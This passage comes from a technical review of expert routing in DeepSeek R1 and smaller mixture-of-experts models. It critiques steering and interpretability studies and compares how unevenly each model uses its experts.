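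The evidence from Olson and colleagues is too weak to support their conclusion that R1's experts specialise by thought process and even control high-level reasoning. They did not change the use of any expert, so they have no evidence of control. Their autoencoder was also trained on the same vectors that the router reads, so tokens that share a strong feature have similar vectors in that respect. The router tends to choose similar experts for similar vectors, whatever the feature represents. In the analysis without the autoencoder, the experts used most often for "Wait" and "hypothesis" were also often used for "reactor" and "microscope".

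### Amplifying two experts

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, did change how R1 uses its experts. They looked for experts associated with the marker that opens a reasoning trace. If $m$ is the marker and $e$ is the use of a given expert, their measure is

$$\text{nPMI}(m,e) = \frac{\log_2 \dfrac{p(e \mid m)}{p(e)}}{-\log_2 p(m,e)}$$

The score is 0 if an expert's use and the marker are unrelated and 1 if they occur only together. Suppose 30 traces total 300,000 tokens and each contains one opening marker. An expert used for all 30 markers and only 30 other tokens scores 0.92. An expert used for all 30 markers and for 1 in 32 tokens overall, the average in R1, scores 0.38. To favour experts that start reasoning, the researchers subtracted the scores for the closing marker and for the word "Alternatively".

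On mathematics problems, the top two were expert 182 in layer 39 and expert 126 in layer 29. The researchers multiplied the weights of these two by 64 whenever the router chose them. R1's accuracy changed as follows:

| Test | Always the likeliest token (%) | Average of 16 sampled answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3 → 83.3 | 74.8 → 76.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 63.3 → 73.3 | 68.5 → 67.7 |

The paper's headline result is the ten-point gain in the first column, or three problems out of thirty on each test. The researchers had chosen the number of experts and the multiplier on AIME 2024 itself, where accuracy with two experts varied between 3.3 and 83.3 per cent depending on the multiplier. With sampled answers, the gain almost disappears on the first test and becomes a small loss on the second. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that sampling dilutes the effect, but the sampled results are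 the better estimate because they average 480 answers per test instead of 30.

Multiplying the weights of the top five experts by 256 made R1 produce meaningless repetition and solve no problems. With the same multiplier, accuracy was 73.3 per cent for two random experts and 60.0 per cent for the top two, so much of the collapse may come from amplifying five experts instead of two.

Physics had the same top two experts as mathematics, but the five experts identified from biology questions included none of the five from mathematics. Amplifying the top two for biology lowered accuracy on biology from 79.0 to 73.9 per cent. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a small set of experts controls reasoning in general. Wang, Chen and colleagues call the "cognitive expert" a hypothetical construct. They report similar experts in Qwen3-235B, but the mathematics row must be a mistake,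 because it repeats R1's list and includes an expert 182, while Qwen3-235B has only 128 experts per layer.

### Language and refusal

*Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) reviews earlier evidence that mixture-of-experts models route different languages differently in their early and late layers but similarly in the middle ones, and that promoting middle-layer experts often used for English improved performance in other languages. It also cites work showing that switching chosen experts on or off can change a model's safety behaviour. *Mixture of Tunable Experts* (2025) modifies R1's behaviour through its experts while the model is running. Researchers can't use the dense students to determine whether R1's refusals depend on its routing in this way.

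### Small mixture-of-experts models as stand-ins

GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are far cheaper to run than R1 and do have routers. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) gives the layout of the GPT-OSS models and Qwen3-30B-A3B, shown here beside R1:

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token | Share chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 4 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 6.3 |
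| GPT-OSS-120B | 128 | 4 | 3.1 |
| R1 | 256 | 8 | 3.1 |

GPT-OSS-20B has so few experts that tokens in different responses more often get the same ones by coincidence. Each expert also has to handle a wider range of text. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes a randomly picked expert that handles words for injuries, code and legal citations, endings of brand names, and electronic components. A researcher who looked only at medical text might have called it a medical expert.

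*DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with R1. It measures how unevenly five models use their experts within a subject, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between actual use and perfectly even use, averaged over layers. With natural logarithms, a model that used half its experts equally and never used the rest would score 0.69.

| Model | General knowledge | Mathematics | Medicine | Law |
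|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.47 | 0.67 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| R1-0528 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

On medical questions, R1-0528's score is what a model would get by using about 73 per cent of its experts equally, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking's corresponds to about 34 per cent. R1-0528 also uses more of the same experts from one subject to the next. The small Qwen3 model is a good guide to the large one but a poor guide to R1, so the difference probably comes from how each company designs and trains its models rather than from size. These findings don't contradict those of Olson and colleagues, who compared R1 with Mixtral and looked at word senses instead of subjects. Wang, Lu and colleagues' results cover only the beginning of R1's longer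 reasoning, because they stopped every response at 1,024 tokens and R1's traces on AIME run to about 9,000.

Small models are more useful for testing whether routing follows reasoning at all. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng had GPT-5.5 label each segment of Qwen3-30B-A3B's traces as one of six types, such as planning, reflection or stating a conclusion. They trained probes to predict the type from the router's scores for a single token. The probes reached an F1 score of 0.61, compared with 0.10 for always guessing the most common type. For planning, reflection and conclusions, six of the ten experts most strongly associated with each were the same across six data sets, from mathematics to common sense.

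Probes on the model's ordinary activations did slightly better, at 0.66. This is expected, because the router computes its scores from those activations. A dense student's activations could therefore contain the same information about planning and reflection, even though the student has no experts.

Wang, Fayyaz and Peng also changed the routing of four mixture-of-experts models, including a GPT-OSS model, on four tests. Suppressing or promoting experts associated with a type of reasoning shortened responses in all 16 combinations of model and test, by a median of 30.4 per cent, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.5 points. Changing the same number of random experts lengthened responses in 14 of the 16. The researchers chose their settings on separate questions, so this is stronger evidence than the result from amplifying two experts in R1. They did not test R1, and they caution that these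 associations don't establish what an expert causally controls.

Other properties of routing vary even among small models. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) measured routing quality on hard mathematics problems in Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE, and found that it differed clearly between models. A finding that recurs across several model families is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about R1, but any claim about a specific number or expert has to be tested in R1 itself.

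### Hardware and replication

Wang, Chen and colleagues ran R1 on 16 NVIDIA H20 GPUs. Olson and colleagues used Intel Gaudi 3 accelerators, and Goodfire built its own software to run and train at this scale but gives no hardware figures. DeepSeek's service for V3 uses at least 32 GPUs to read prompts and 320 to generate text, but a research group needs far fewer because it doesn't have to serve many users quickly.

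The cost of running R1 may also limit how much data researchers use to study it. Olson and colleagues trained their autoencoder on 200,000 tokens from one game, while Baek and Tegmark trained their crosscoders for the students on 400 million tokens.

There has been little replication of the specific findings. Two groups have named experts in R1 that they associate with reasoning, but their lists don't support each other. Olson and colleagues looked only at layer 7. Wang, Chen and colleagues list only one expert in that layer, number 197, for chemistry, and it is not among the experts that recurred for "Wait". The broader finding that routing changes with the type of reasoning has better support, because separate groups using different methods found signs of it in R1 and in Qwen3-30B-A3B.
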